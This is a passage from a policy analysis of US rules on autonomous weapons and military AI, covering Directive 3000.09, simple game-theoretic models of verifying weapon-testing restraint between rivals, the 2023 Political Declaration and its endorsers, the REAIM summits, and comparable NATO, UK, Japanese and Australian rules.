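American officials describe the rule in conflicting ways, which makes the signal harder to read. In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS that a human operator had "always been in the loop" and that the directive maintains this. Two months earlier, the Congressional Research Service had told Congress that the requirement for human judgment does not mean that a weapon operates with a human in the loop.

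The research service describes a human as "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" of an operator-supervised one and "out of the loop" of a fully autonomous one. The directive permits all three types.

Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, explains that the drafters deliberately left out the phrase "human in the loop". He thinks the phrase causes confusion because people use it at two levels. At the tactical level, it means that a person chooses or approves each target. At the operational level, it means only that a commander authorised the mission and is responsible for it. He imagines a pilot launching a missile that searches for enemy aircraft with computer vision and can't be called off. There is a human in the operational loop but not in the tactical one. The official's statement is therefore defensible in the operational sense but false in the tactical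 sense, and the official didn't specify which was meant.

Other officials have also used terms loosely. A senior Air Force official once professed a commitment to "meaningful human control" over the use of force, a campaigners' phrase that the US government has consistently opposed. American policy did promise a human in the loop in one area, decisions about using nuclear weapons, in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

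A rival that took the defence official literally would regard the first American missile to choose its own targets as a broken promise, even if the missile had passed both senior reviews. A rival that had studied the directive would expect such a missile but might decide that American officials can't be trusted to describe their own rules. A year before the official spoke to NOTUS, Horowitz recommended that officials stop talking about a human "in the loop" and emphasise human responsibility for the use of force. His main worry is that the myth discourages American developers from building autonomous weapons, but his advice would also make the standard easier for foreigners to understand.

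### How likely is a cheat to get caught?

Poor visibility does the most damage when both sides could gain by cheating. Suppose two states with the prisoner's-dilemma payoffs both run decoy trials every year. Each will continue until it catches the other skipping them, after which both hurry for good. Let *q* be the chance that a state which secretly skips its trials gets caught that year. Let *δ*, the discount factor, be the value a state places on a point next year compared with a point now, so a state with a *δ* of 0.9 values next year's point at nine-tenths of this year's.

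1. Skipping the trials for one year brings 5 points instead of 4, a gain of 1.
2. With probability *q*, the other side finds out. The cheat then gets 2 points instead of 4 in every later year, a loss of 2 a year.
3. Seen from today, that loss is 2*δ* + 2*δ*² + 2*δ*³ and so on, which adds up to 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*).
4. Cheating doesn't pay if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain, so *q* × 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*) must be at least 1.
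5. Rearranging gives *δ*(1 + 2*q*) ≥ 1, and so restraint is stable when *δ* ≥ 1/(1 + 2*q*).

A state that cheats undetected faces the same choice a year later, so the condition also applies to a state that plans to cheat for many years.

| Chance of detection each year (*q*) | Average time until a persistent cheat gets caught | Lowest discount factor at which restraint is stable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 0.33 |
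| 0.5 | 2 years | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 4 years | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 0.83 |
| 0.05 | 20 years | 0.91 |

If detection is certain, the threshold is one-third, as before. If the chance of detection is only one in ten, a government will keep up its trials only if it values next year at least 83 per cent as much as this year. A stable government in peacetime might well be that patient, but one that expects a war within two years probably isn't.

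Both states have to satisfy the condition, and their chances of getting caught may differ. Suppose journalists, whistleblowers and members of Congress give a rival a 25 per cent chance each year of learning that the Pentagon has skipped its trials, while the Pentagon has only a 5 per cent chance of catching the rival. The United States then needs a discount factor of at least 0.67, and the rival needs one of at least 0.91. American openness makes the American promise more believable but doesn't make the rival's cheating easier to detect.

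The formula also assumes that nobody mistakes an accident for a breach. Let *f* be the yearly chance that a careful state faces a false accusation that ends restraint, and let *q* now be the chance that a cheat faces an accusation for any reason. The same steps give a threshold of 1/(1 + 2*q* − 3*f*). With *q* at 10 per cent and *f* at 5 per cent, the threshold rises from 0.83 to 0.95. With *f* at 7 per cent, it exceeds 1, so no government that prefers a point now to a point later would keep its trials going. Vague statements about humans in the loop can cause such false accusations.

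States with assurance-game payoffs have no reason to cheat in secret, because haste against a careful rival brings them 3 points instead of 4. But each will choose care only if it believes the other is more likely than not to be careful. Suppose a rival puts that chance at 40 per cent before the Pentagon publishes records of its trials. If a careful Pentagon would publish convincing records nine times out of ten, and a hasty one could fake them half the time, the rival's estimate should rise to about 55 per cent, and it will choose care. If a hasty Pentagon could fake them eight times out of ten, the estimate reaches only 43 per cent, and the rival will still hurry. A disclosure therefore helps only to the extent that a careless military would have difficulty producing it.

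### Publishing rules, counts and methods

Horowitz and Scharre set out a range of possible disclosures in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). They call these confidence-building measures, meaning steps that states take alone or together to build trust and prevent unintended wars. The model is the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. They offered their list for discussion and did not endorse every item.

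The simplest measure is to publish the policy, and the Pentagon has cleared its directive on autonomous weapons for public release. Foreign analysts can therefore examine the text, as Scharre (2023) did in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. Horowitz believes the directive sends a strong international signal and gives other countries a model. But a hasty military could publish the same text. Horowitz and Scharre concede that stating principles doesn't create procedures to make people follow them, and that a statement plainly at odds with a state's conduct can discredit the norm itself.

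A yearly count of reviews would be better evidence. The Pentagon could announce how many weapons had entered the senior review, passed, failed or received a waiver, without naming any of them. It must already send the defence committees an annual report on approvals and deployments, so it has much of this information. Publishing false figures would be risky, because members of Congress who had seen the real ones could expose them. But a rival could learn little from the count about how demanding the reviews were, since ten approvals and no rejections could mean either that the weapons were excellent or that the officials approved everything.

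Horowitz and Scharre also propose that militaries publish how they test their AI, without revealing what particular weapons can do. For the tank-hunting drone, the Pentagon might disclose that it requires trials against decoys and jamming, that an independent office sets the conditions, and that a software update triggers new trials. States could then agree on common testing standards. Nobody could enforce or verify these, but they would give governments that wanted to be careful a shared reference point.

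In their view, public statements about testing are more convincing when a government also invests heavily in testing. By that measure, the Pentagon's request to cut its operational test office by two-thirds signals a weaker commitment to testing, and foreign governments can see the request.

### Accidents and legal reviews

A military that reports its own accidents embarrasses itself and its suppliers. A careless military would rather hide its accidents, so the reports are fairly good evidence of care. The central record of failures proposed in the Senate's draft defence bill could supply material for such reports, though the record itself would inform American officials, not foreign ones. The numbers would need careful interpretation, because a rise in reported accidents could mean that drones are failing more often or that crews are reporting more honestly.

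Reporting matters most when a malfunction affects the rival. If an American drone strays across a border after a software fault, a prompt private explanation makes the other side less likely to mistake the incident for an attack or a change of policy. Horowitz and Scharre suggest a hotline for such cases, and Shugart recommends giving uncrewed craft a way to signal that their operators have lost control of them. But Shugart also observes that Beijing seems to treat military communication links as a reward for better American behaviour, so it could close the hotline when the two sides most need it.

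The United States encourages other countries to conduct rigorous legal weapons reviews, in which military lawyers decide whether a new weapon can comply with the law of war, but it doesn't share its own reviews of specific weapons. Horowitz and Scharre see this as a precedent for disclosing test procedures without results. Publishing the reviews would be of limited help. A lawyer can find a drone lawful for attacking tanks in open desert without deciding whether 100 decoy trials were enough, and a summary detailed enough to reassure a rival might reveal where the army intended to use the drone.

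### Inviting observers

The Pentagon could invite foreign officers to watch a drone trial. They might see the drone ignore an inflatable tank, turn back at the edge of its assigned area and stop when its operator tells it to. A trial would be harder to fake than a press release, but the Pentagon would choose which trial they saw and could load different software the next day. A series of visits at short notice would be more convincing than one rehearsed demonstration.

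Observers might learn more from watching crews train than from inspecting their drones. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a paper on nuclear risk, argues that psychology and organisational behaviour will shape how people use AI more than the technology itself will. An operator's practice in rejecting the machine's suggestions is a safeguard that an inspection of the drone would miss.

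China may not welcome the invitation. Shugart reports that China tends to think verification favours the stronger side, partly because some Chinese experts believe the United States misused arms-control inspections against the Soviet Union. China also tends to see trust as a condition for verification, whereas Western governments usually hope verification will create trust. It prefers arrangements among many countries to bilateral ones. The United States would avoid some of these objections if it invited several countries at once and asked for no return visit.

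### Watching behaviour instead of code

Horowitz and Scharre point out that other countries can see how an autonomous ship or aircraft behaves even though they can't inspect its code. They therefore suggest an agreement on autonomous incidents, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union regulated dangerous manoeuvres by their navies. It might, for example, cover how close an autonomous boat may come to a foreign warship. The best rules would be self-enforcing, because a state that broke them would hurt itself.

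A state could also announce rules for its own craft without waiting for an agreement. Horowitz and Scharre's example is a declaration that an autonomous ship will fire back if fired on. If every country made the same declaration and programmed its ships never to shoot first, all of them would be safer. They compare this to announcing that you will drive on the right and suggesting that others do the same. Such an announcement works only if everybody wants to avoid a crash. Shugart lists the programming among the things outsiders can't readily verify, so a rival would learn whether the declaration was true only in a confrontation.

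Shugart also wants the United States to make a unilateral declaration, in coordination with allies, before negotiating with China. His version would reserve the right to suspend the rules at any time. That right makes the declaration easier for an American admiral to accept but gives a rival less reason to rely on it.

Another proposal is to mark autonomous craft with paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts that show how autonomous they are. Horowitz and Scharre contrast this with a fighter pilot who tips a wing to show the missiles underneath. The missiles are visible, but a navy could label its software falsely. Many craft also have several modes, and operators have caused accidents by misunderstanding their own machines. A foreign captain interpreting a coloured light could easily make worse mistakes. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal people trust but misunderstand can be at least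 as dangerous as no signal.

A commitment to keep autonomous craft out of particular areas would be easier to monitor, because it depends on where the craft are, not what their software does. But the areas where a clash is most likely are often disputed, and a government may fear that staying out will weaken its claim. Small or stealthy drones could also enter undetected.

The record of such rules is moderately encouraging. The 1972 agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions, although Soviet warships deliberately bumped American ships in the 1980s. The agreement is a limited model because most of the safety margin has little to do with how considerately ships behave at sea. A navy could obey every rule about safe distances in peacetime and still skip the trials that would show how its drones behave in a war.

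### Paying for credibility

CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 study by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner at a Georgetown University research centre, applies the four kinds of costly signal to AI:

| Kind of signal | When the state pays | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk cost | At the start | Large investments in test facilities |
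| Instalment cost | Repeatedly, in the future | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible cost | At the start, but it can recover some of the money | Investment in AI whose workings people can interpret |

Instalment costs seem best suited to the detection problem. If the Pentagon has to pay for verification every year, a rival gets a new chance each year to notice if it stops, which raises *q*.

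*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why recent evidence is so valuable. It examines how the United States could reassure adversaries if it acquired AI far more powerful than any rival's, a much more extreme case than a drone directive. Intentions change as new people take office and current officials change their minds, so a signal that would convince a rival if American intentions were fixed may fail. Power changes too, and a government that holds back while its drones are easy to fool hasn't shown that it would hold back once they worked well enough to win a war. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit.

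Modest signals could still work under their argument. A rival that is already unsure what the United States will do may need only a little more confidence to change its own behaviour. In the assurance game, a rise in confidence from 45 to 55 per cent is enough.

### What disclosure gives away

The main objection to this openness is still that it could show an enemy how to fool the drone. CSET acknowledges the tension between transparency and security, and advises governments to consider whether to reveal something, how, and through which channels. A private briefing can reassure a rival's generals without informing every armed group that owns a drone, but the privacy doesn't help if those generals are the likely enemy.

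Horowitz and Scharre raise a second problem with disclosure, which would arise only if it worked. A rival that learned to test properly would have drones that were less likely to start a fight by accident or kill civilians, but they would also be more effective in battle and might kill more American soldiers. Horowitz and Scharre don't decide whether reliable or unreliable enemy drones would be worse. The answer surely depends on how likely a war is, since accidents are the greater danger between countries that expect to stay at peace.

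They suggest sharing only general information about procedures, which would limit both drawbacks. But general information is also the easiest to fake. Disclosing the count of reviews would avoid much of this dilemma, because the count would be awkward to falsify and would give an enemy almost no help in fooling a drone. It might reveal roughly how many autonomous weapons were on the way, which is presumably one reason the Pentagon has not disclosed it.

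## What does the 2023 Political Declaration ask, and who has joined it?

In the 2023 Political Declaration, the United States promised other governments that it would release "appropriate information" about how it carries out ten measures for military AI, but the Pentagon publishes no count of its weapon reviews. The declaration creates no legal duties and provides for no inspections.

### From The Hague to the launch

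The State Department released the first version of the declaration on 16 February 2023, the last day of the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summit in The Hague. The summit also produced a more general document. The Biden administration wanted to define irresponsible behaviour in "far more granular detail", according to Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

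For months the declaration had no announced endorsers. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law, quotes an official who in August still called it a "launch pad" for talks among endorsing states. Meanwhile, American diplomats consulted allies and revised the text. Vice President Harris announced 32 endorsers on 1 November, and the State Department issued the final version on 9 November. At the formal launch a few days later, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) listed 45 states besides the United States.

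### The ten measures

Most of the measures come from existing Pentagon rules. Steene and Jenks identify the sources of the measures on senior oversight and bias. The other matches in this table are based on comparing the wording.

| Endorsing states should | Origin |
|---|---|
| A. Make their armed forces adopt and implement the declaration's principles | New |
| B. Take steps, such as legal reviews, to use military AI lawfully, and consider using it to protect civilians | Existing law, except for the part about using AI to protect civilians |
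| C. Have senior officials oversee AI whose use has serious consequences | The directive's senior review, in a looser form |
| D. Take steps to minimise unintended bias | The Pentagon's "equitable" principle and a similar NATO one |
| E. Make sure that personnel take appropriate care | The Pentagon's "responsible" principle |
| F. Let their own defence staff audit the methods and data behind a system | The "traceable" principle |
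| G. Train users to understand a system's limits and not to trust it too readily | The directive's training rule, plus the warning about trust |
| H. Give each system well-defined uses | The "reliable" principle |
| I. Test systems throughout their lives, and check that those that keep learning stay safe | The directive's rules on testing and retesting |
| J. Install safeguards against failure, such as a way to switch a system off | The directive and the "governable" principle |

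The declaration therefore added little to what the Pentagon already required of itself. Its main addition was a wider scope. Steene and Jenks explain that "military AI capabilities" include systems for payroll, recruitment, intelligence and decision support as well as weapons. Software that recommends a building for attack may fall outside Directive 3000.09, but the declaration covers it. Much more of the text would be new to a state with no policy on military AI, because the measure on lawful use is the only one that mainly repeats an existing legal duty.

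If an endorsing government builds the tank-hunting drone, then under the declaration its lawyers should review the drone, a senior official should oversee it, and engineers should test it and provide safeguards. But the declaration doesn't set a number of decoy trials, name the officials who must approve the drone, or require it to turn back at the edge of its search area. One government could run ten trials and another 3,000, and both could claim to have done "appropriate and rigorous" testing. Steene and Jenks sensibly say that testing should be stricter where a failure would do more harm, but each government decides how strict its own testing must be.

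Endorsers also commit to publicising their support, releasing information about implementation, continuing to talk to one another and promoting the measures elsewhere. The commitment to release information could do most to reassure a rival, but each state decides how much is appropriate. The audit measure doesn't help outsiders either, because it gives access only to a state's own defence personnel.

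### What changed between February and November

The February version had 12 points, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists in full. A comparison with the November text shows that the United States mostly softened it:

- In February, appropriate care included "appropriate levels of human judgment", the central phrase of Directive 3000.09. The November version asks only for appropriate care.
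- In February, states were to build in the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaved. By November, this was only an example of a suitable safeguard.
- February's call to "adopt, publish, and implement" principles lost the word "publish", although endorsers still promise to release some information.
- A line about applying the practices to exports of military AI disappeared.
- So did a clause on human control of nuclear weapons.

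The second change could matter for the tank-hunting drone. Under the February wording, a drone that nobody could stop after launch would have fallen short unless it could shut itself down. Under the November wording, its manufacturer could argue that a short battery life was a sufficient safeguard.

A few changes made the text stronger. Under the February version, each state would adopt principles for responsible use. The November version changed this to "these principles", which leaves governments less room to write easier ones. It also added the warning about trusting machines too readily and the suggestion that states use AI to protect civilians.

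The United States may have accepted weaker wording to attract more endorsers, as is common in diplomacy. The only direct evidence that allies influenced the wording concerns the nuclear clause.

### The nuclear clause

The deleted clause called on states to keep human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made this commitment in 2022. The note in the American Journal of International Law calls the clause the declaration's one significant innovation, because the rest was Pentagon and NATO practice, offered for other states to adopt.

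*Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) reports that the United States removed the wording after consultations with allies suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion". The wording returned in September 2024 in the Blueprint for Action, the outcome document of the second REAIM summit, in Seoul. More than 60 countries endorsed the Blueprint, including four with nuclear weapons: the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan.

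China did not endorse the Blueprint, mainly because of its nuclear language, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. Yet two months later, President Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden on the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. These positions may be consistent, because the Blueprint covers actions that inform a decision, which might include the work of early-warning software, while the presidents spoke only about the decision itself.

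Support for the idea has since weakened, at least in public. In 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies.

### Who endorsed it

The number of endorsers rose quickly and then levelled off. The declaration had 46 by its launch, including the United States, and about a dozen more joined over the following year. When the Congressional Research Service updated its briefing in March 2026, it still used the count of 58 from 27 November 2024. There appears to be no later official count.

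Most of the 45 states that joined the United States at the launch were its allies:

| Relationship with the United States | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| NATO members, counting Sweden, which joined the alliance in 2024 | 29 | Britain, France, Germany, Turkey |
| Other treaty allies | 3 | Australia, Japan, South Korea |
| Other states | 13 | Singapore, Austria, Morocco, Malawi, San Marino |

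Some of these countries, including Britain, France, South Korea and Turkey, build advanced military AI. Others, such as San Marino and Malawi, presumably have very little military AI to restrain. None of the 45 is a military rival of the United States. But Greece and Turkey are rivals of each other, and the declaration could in principle reassure them even if it does nothing to reassure the United States and China.

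Before the endorsers first met, Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, praised the effort but called the group "a hodgepodge of nations". In The Blaze's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies*, he added that the countries whose military AI should worry Americans most were absent. The article listed China, Russia, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Israel among the missing. Israel has since joined, but the main rivals of the United States have not.

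### China, Russia, India, Israel and Turkey

China hasn't endorsed the declaration, but it has called for some of the same things. In a submission to the UN, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), the Chinese Foreign Ministry supported human control of weapon systems, compliance with humanitarian law, training, and a testing system based on levels of risk. It also urged all countries, especially major powers, not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI, and called for support for the UN and for rules based on broad participation. China therefore seems to object less to careful testing than to American leadership and to rules that might preserve an American lead.

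Russia hasn't endorsed it either. The organisers of the Hague summit did not invite Russia, and it was also absent from the 2026 summit. It did send the UN its views on military AI, which the Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025) reproduces alongside those of other governments. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that Russia has insisted on limiting the separate UN talks on autonomous weapons to "lethal" weapons. China, Israel and the United States took the same position. Most states wanted to drop the word, partly because it might exclude weapons that injure people or damage objects.

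India supports "appropriate" regulation of how militaries use AI, but not of the technology itself. The Government of India's *UNSG Submission* describes human judgement and oversight as essential and mentions a framework that India is developing to evaluate trustworthy AI in defence. The submission doesn't mention the American declaration. India also didn't join the Seoul summit's document, and CENJOWS's *AI in Warfare* describes India's approach as "wait and watch". India has been more active at the UN, where it co-sponsored informal talks on military AI in June 2026, according to NDTV, an Indian broadcaster.

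Israel told the UN in 2025 that it had recently endorsed the declaration and looked forward to joining future meetings. *Israel's input following UNGA resolution 79/239* repeats the measures on legal review, appropriate care and senior oversight almost word for word, but omits those on rigorous testing, audits, training and switching off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Israel presented its list as a selection, so the omissions don't prove that it rejects the other measures, but its choices do suggest which measures it finds easiest to publicise.

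Turkey endorsed the declaration at its launch and the third REAIM document in 2026. A Turkish company makes the Kargu-2, the drone at the centre of the dispute over autonomous weapons in Libya. Neither endorsement is evidence that Turkey has changed how it tests or uses its drones.

### The meetings start, then stop

Endorsing states held their first plenary meeting on 19 and 20 March 2024. The State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries, according to Akin Gump. By then 54 states had endorsed the declaration, so at least six countries attended without endorsing it. The endorsers planned three working groups and chose Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States to chair them.

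It is hard to find changes in national policy that resulted from the declaration. There appears to be no public register of what each endorser has done, although they all promised to release information. Some endorsers already had policies on military AI before the declaration. France published a strategy in 2019, Australia a method for ethical AI in defence in 2020, and Britain its own policy in 2022. In 2021, NATO adopted principles much like the Pentagon's. If these countries now test their systems carefully, the declaration may not be the reason.

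The second Trump administration seems to have dropped the initiative without formally leaving it. Just Security reports that the process stopped when the administration changed in 2025. There is no public sign that the United States has withdrawn its endorsement. *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, by Horowitz and Kahn, uses the past tense for the declaration's work to help other countries develop expertise. Both have followed the subject closely, and Horowitz was a Pentagon official when the United States issued the declaration.

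The administration has been more openly hostile to similar efforts at the UN. In October 2025 it voted against a resolution on military AI, though the United States had supported an earlier version. The resolution's main practical step was a three-day informal meeting, but American diplomats argued that the resolution could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology and over American forces.

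### Three summits, three documents

The REAIM summits have outlasted the American initiative. Their documents aren't legally binding either, but they show how American and Chinese support has changed:

| Summit | Document | Endorsers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
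| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at first, later 45 | No | No |

Sources disagree on whether China endorsed the document from the first summit. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that China endorsed neither of the two earlier documents, but RSIS and the American Journal of International Law both report that it endorsed the first. Dawn is probably wrong, because the journal's account is based on the official list.

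The Call to Action mainly promised further discussion and invited states to write national policies. The Blueprint set out 20 actions and included the nuclear clause. The organisers of the third summit wanted a document about putting the principles into practice, and the result, Pathways to Action (REAIM, 2026), is more detailed but again omits the nuclear clause. It calls for risk assessments before deployment, tests that match a system's risks, audit trails, incident reports and an official in each country to coordinate the work. It also suggests that states exchange information on their legal review methods, arrange visits to facilities and consider ways to communicate in a crisis. A rival could learn more from these steps than from the American declaration, but governments may limit them for national security reasons.

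Only 35 of the 85 countries that attended the third summit endorsed the document at first. RSIS counted 40 by late February, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that governments unsure of their future relations with Washington were reluctant to sign a text Washington might oppose. RSIS also points to the summit's postponement from 2025 and to friction between the United States and Europe, including over Greenland.

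Much of Pathways to Action resembles what the United States had asked of others in 2023, such as legal reviews, training, well-defined uses and rigorous testing. The United States' refusal to endorse the document is therefore fairly strong evidence that American support depended on who was in office. Of the 45 states that joined the United States at the declaration's launch, 34 are nonetheless on the Spanish list of endorsers. The 11 that aren't include Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, three NATO members that border Russia.

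China's delegation in A Coruña repeated that weapons must remain under human control and promised that China would not engage in an AI arms race. According to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, the Beijing Daily journalist Jin Liang said China didn't sign because the principles were vague and might lock in the advantage of countries that were already ahead, and because China needed room to catch up. Jin also thought that both powers feared a rival might break its commitments undetected, and called this a classic prisoner's dilemma. Jin's analysis is not an official explanation, but American officials express the same fear about China.

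### Does the declaration set a floor?

Supporters see the declaration as a minimum standard on which states can build. Steene and Jenks call it "only a first step". It gives a small country buying its first AI targeting system a list of questions to ask the manufacturer, and contacts in other defence ministries that have already asked them. Horowitz and Kahn argue that militaries want to learn how to use AI safely, and that practical exchanges can help while formal negotiations move slowly.

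The declaration may also have helped broaden diplomatic debate from autonomous weapons to military AI in general. UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, credits it and the REAIM summits with this shift. The General Assembly's first resolution on military AI, in December 2024, built on the broader debate.

Critics doubt that such a loose standard can restrain anyone. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, warned in *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) that any state could endorse the principles and then "violate them with impunity". He was discussing the February version, and the November text is weaker in most respects.

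Klare is right that an endorsement is weak evidence of a government's intentions. Suppose an observer thinks a government is equally likely to be careful or careless. If nine in ten careful governments would endorse the declaration, and eight in ten careless ones would too, to please the United States, an endorsement should raise the observer's estimate that the government is careful from 50 to only 53 per cent. A refusal is also hard to interpret. China and India may have had political reasons not to join an American initiative, however carefully they test their weapons.

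The declaration commits endorsers to certain procedures but sets almost no standard for how well they carry them out. An endorser that does no legal reviews or tests has clearly broken its word, but one that does them badly probably hasn't, or at least nobody could prove it. The declaration is still useful to countries that had no procedures, but much less useful to a rival that wants to know whether American drones have passed enough decoy trials.

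### A declaration or a treaty

Some campaigners made the more serious complaint that the United States issued the declaration to prevent a treaty. An official of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons, called it an attempt to "radically undermine" work on a new agreement. Shannon Bugos of the Arms Control Association also linked the declaration to the UN talks on autonomous weapons, where many states wanted a binding ban.

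The timing and American policy make this motive plausible. The United States opposed a binding treaty well before 2023, and the declaration gave it an alternative to offer. But the United States also took part in the UN talks. In May 2023 it and six other countries proposed draft articles setting out which autonomous weapons existing law already forbids and how states should comply. The United States argued that humanitarian law already covers these weapons and that governments need guidance on applying it. A government could sincerely believe this and also want to avoid a treaty.

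If the declaration was meant to stop other countries from seeking a treaty, it largely failed. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to move towards negotiating a new instrument on autonomous weapons, without specifying whether it should be legally binding. At least 18 of them had endorsed the declaration at its launch, including France, Germany and Italy. Austria endorsed the declaration and agreed to help chair its working groups, but it has also sponsored UN resolutions on autonomous weapons, so it evidently saw no contradiction between the two. More states might have joined the 42 without the declaration, but nobody can test that.

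Treaty supporters have also made slow progress for reasons unrelated to the declaration. The UN group works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. After more than ten years of talks, the group has not agreed on a definition of the weapons. In July 2023 the UN Secretary-General called for a binding treaty by 2026, and the group's current mandate ends at the close of that year. States could negotiate in the General Assembly or outside the UN, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions, but a treaty without the major military powers would have the same gap as the declaration.

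A treaty would do little by itself to stop secret cheating. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, a state that skips one year's decoy trials gains 1 point, and if it gets caught it loses 2 points in every later year. Suppose it values each year at 80 per cent of the one before:

1. The future loss from getting caught is worth 2 × 0.8/(1 − 0.8), or 8 points today.
2. If the chance of getting caught is 5 per cent, the loss must be at least 1/0.05, or 20 points, to deter cheating.
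3. The legal and diplomatic penalty for breaking a treaty would therefore have to be worth another 12 points.
4. If the chance of getting caught is 25 per cent, a loss of 4 points is enough, and the state is deterred without a treaty.

Inspections could raise the chance of detection, but a treaty would have to include them, and tests of military software are difficult to inspect.

A treaty would help more against open abandonment. The Trump administration could let the declaration's meetings lapse without a vote in Congress, a formal notice or a public explanation. A government leaving a treaty usually has to announce its decision, and often has to wait for a set period. A rival would then have some warning before the American commitment ended, and could keep up its own decoy trials in the meantime.

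## Have other states adopted comparable rules?

Several American allies have written rules for their own military AI since the Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012, and some copied American wording or credited American documents. China and Russia have told other governments that people should control weapons, but neither appears to have published comparable testing and approval requirements for its own forces.

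National rules are better evidence of matching than endorsements of the Political Declaration, because a rule that binds a country's own engineers can delay its weapons.

### Four tests for a match

A rule can resemble an American one without being a response to it. Four questions help to tell the difference:

1. Did the rule come after the American one?
2. Does it borrow American wording?
3. Do its authors cite the American rule?
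4. Would the country have adopted it anyway, because of its laws, its alliances or its wish for reliable weapons?

Almost every other country's rule came after the American one, so timing rules out very little. Shared wording is better evidence of American influence, because two committees are unlikely to write the same long phrases independently. A citation shows that the drafters knew the American text and were willing to acknowledge it. The most important question is whether a country would have acted anyway, but nobody can observe what Japan, for example, would have done without the Pentagon's directive.

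Alliances complicate the last question. If Japan adopts a rule so that its forces can work with American ones, the American rule may well be part of the cause. But Japan would be responding as a partner that depends on the United States, not as a rival reassured by American restraint.

The United States also has three texts that other states could match: the directive, the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles and the 2023 declaration. An ally can copy one and ignore the others.

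### The rules side by side

NATO adopted AI principles for its members in 2021. The UK Ministry of Defence set out its approach in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) and turned it into instructions in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. Japan's Ministry of Defense issued its *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025), and the Australian Department of Defence issued its *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026).

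| Rule | Form | Human involvement | Review | Exceptions and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK policy, 2022 | Policy statement | "Context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets | Legal review of all new weapons | Nobody has to supervise in real time |
| UK JSP 936, 2024 | Directive with compulsory rules | "Meaningful human control" | The ethical risk decides who must approve, up to ministers | Teams can tailor rules they can't meet, if they manage the added risk |
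| NATO, 2021, revised 2024 | Political commitment by members | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility | Members and NATO bodies test and certify | No procedure for approving particular weapons |
| Japan, 2025 | Ministry guideline | "An appropriate level of human judgment" within a responsible chain of command | Legal and policy review before a project starts, then technical reviews at several stages | Covers only research and development; staff assess low-risk systems themselves |
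| Australia, 2026 | Department-wide policy | A named official is always accountable; the form of control varies | Legal review of weapons, plus controls that match the risk | The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, follows its own framework |

None of these rules reproduces the directive's two-stage senior review.

### NATO copied the principles

The clearest borrowing is in NATO's text. When the Pentagon adopted its five AI principles in February 2020, it hoped that others would notice. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, Eric Schmidt, who chaired the board that had recommended them, said they demonstrated American commitment to ethics to "countries around the world". NATO adopted its own principles 20 months later:

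| Subject | Pentagon, 2020 | NATO, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal care | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" |
| Purpose | "explicit, well-defined uses" | "explicit, well-defined use cases" |
| Testing | "testing and assurance within those defined uses" | "testing and assurance within those use cases" |
| Failures | "ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences" | "ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences" |

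NATO's AI principles are so similar to the Pentagon's that the Pentagon's were plainly the main source, although NATO credits "Allied approaches" in general and doesn't name the United States. NATO also added a principle on lawfulness.

The United States belongs to NATO, so American officials could argue for their own wording within the alliance, as they could not in a rival's defence ministry. NATO also wanted a common baseline so that its members' systems could work together. It would probably have adopted some principles without the American example, though in different words.

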